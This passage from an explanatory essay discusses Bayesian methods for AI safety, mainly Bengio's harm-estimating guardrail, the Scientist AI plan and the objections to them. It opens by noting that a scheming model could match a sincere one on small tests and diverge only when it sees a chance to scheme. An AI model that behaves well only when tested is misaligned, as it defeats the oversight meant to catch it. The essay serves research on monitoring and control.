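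A schemer and a sincere model could also give identical answers on the small test sets used in these experiments, and differ only when the schemer detected an opportunity to scheme. The agreement between the two methods is also too imprecise, since their probabilities for a function in the digit experiment typically matched only to within a factor of ten. An error of that size could turn a 5% chance of a schemer into 50%.

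### Bayesian oracles and Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes that a system that considers many hypotheses will be more cautious. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail would check for plausible theories that predict harm, instead of relying on the single best theory of the situation.

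Suppose an agent is about to delete some files, and there are two theories about them. The first, with a posterior probability of 0.9, is that they are spare copies, so the chance of harm is 0.001. The second, with a probability of 0.1, is that they are the only copies, so the chance of harm is 0.8. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.081, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would block the deletion. A more cautious guardrail would use the risk under the worst plausible theory, which is 0.8. A system that sampled one theory from the posterior would estimate the risk as 0.001 nine times out of ten and let the agent proceed.

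The mathematical case for this caution is that Bayes' rule rarely comes close to ruling out the true theory. If the true theory has a prior probability of w, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that its posterior probability will never fall below δw, however much data arrives. With a prior of one in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that limit is 0.00005. A guardrail that considers every theory above the limit will therefore probably include the true one. It will also include many false theories, some of them alarming, and may block a great deal of harmless activity. The guarantee applies only if the true theory is among the hypotheses.

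*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and other colleagues, expanded the idea into a plan for a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly, and neither would have goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues suggested using the system for research and as a guardrail on other AI systems.

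Some objections concern the Scientist AI's lack of goals. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act will be more useful than systems which only answer questions, so economic pressure will favour them. Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other developers build partly answers this objection, but those developers would still have to adopt it.

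Other objections concern the posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues consider it infeasible for realistic language models to maintain a full posterior over their own weights. They also cite an argument that such posteriors can represent uncertainty poorly in highly overparameterised models. These objections apply less to Bengio's proposals, which need a posterior over theories of the world, not necessarily over a network's weights. His proposals still need a way to search an enormous set of theories and judge how well each one explains the evidence.

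Evidence that SGD resembles posterior sampling gives these proposals little support, because SGD would produce only one sample and the proposals are meant to avoid relying on one sample. The in-context sense of "Bayesian" is closer to what they require. Small networks have been Bayesian in this sense on artificial data, so the approach seems possible in principle, but general language models often violate Bayes' rule when answering directly. The sampling experiments with damaged photographs are also a concern, because a guardrail matters most in situations unlike its training data.

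Papamarkou and colleagues, who want to put a Bayesian controller around the language model, face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Repeated calls to the same tool can give evidence that looks independent but shares the same mistakes. Their remedies include checking the controller's probabilities against measured outcomes, giving each piece of evidence less weight, and handing the decision to a person when the conclusion is fragile. Cooling a posterior, which improved predictions on photographs, instead gives the evidence more weight.
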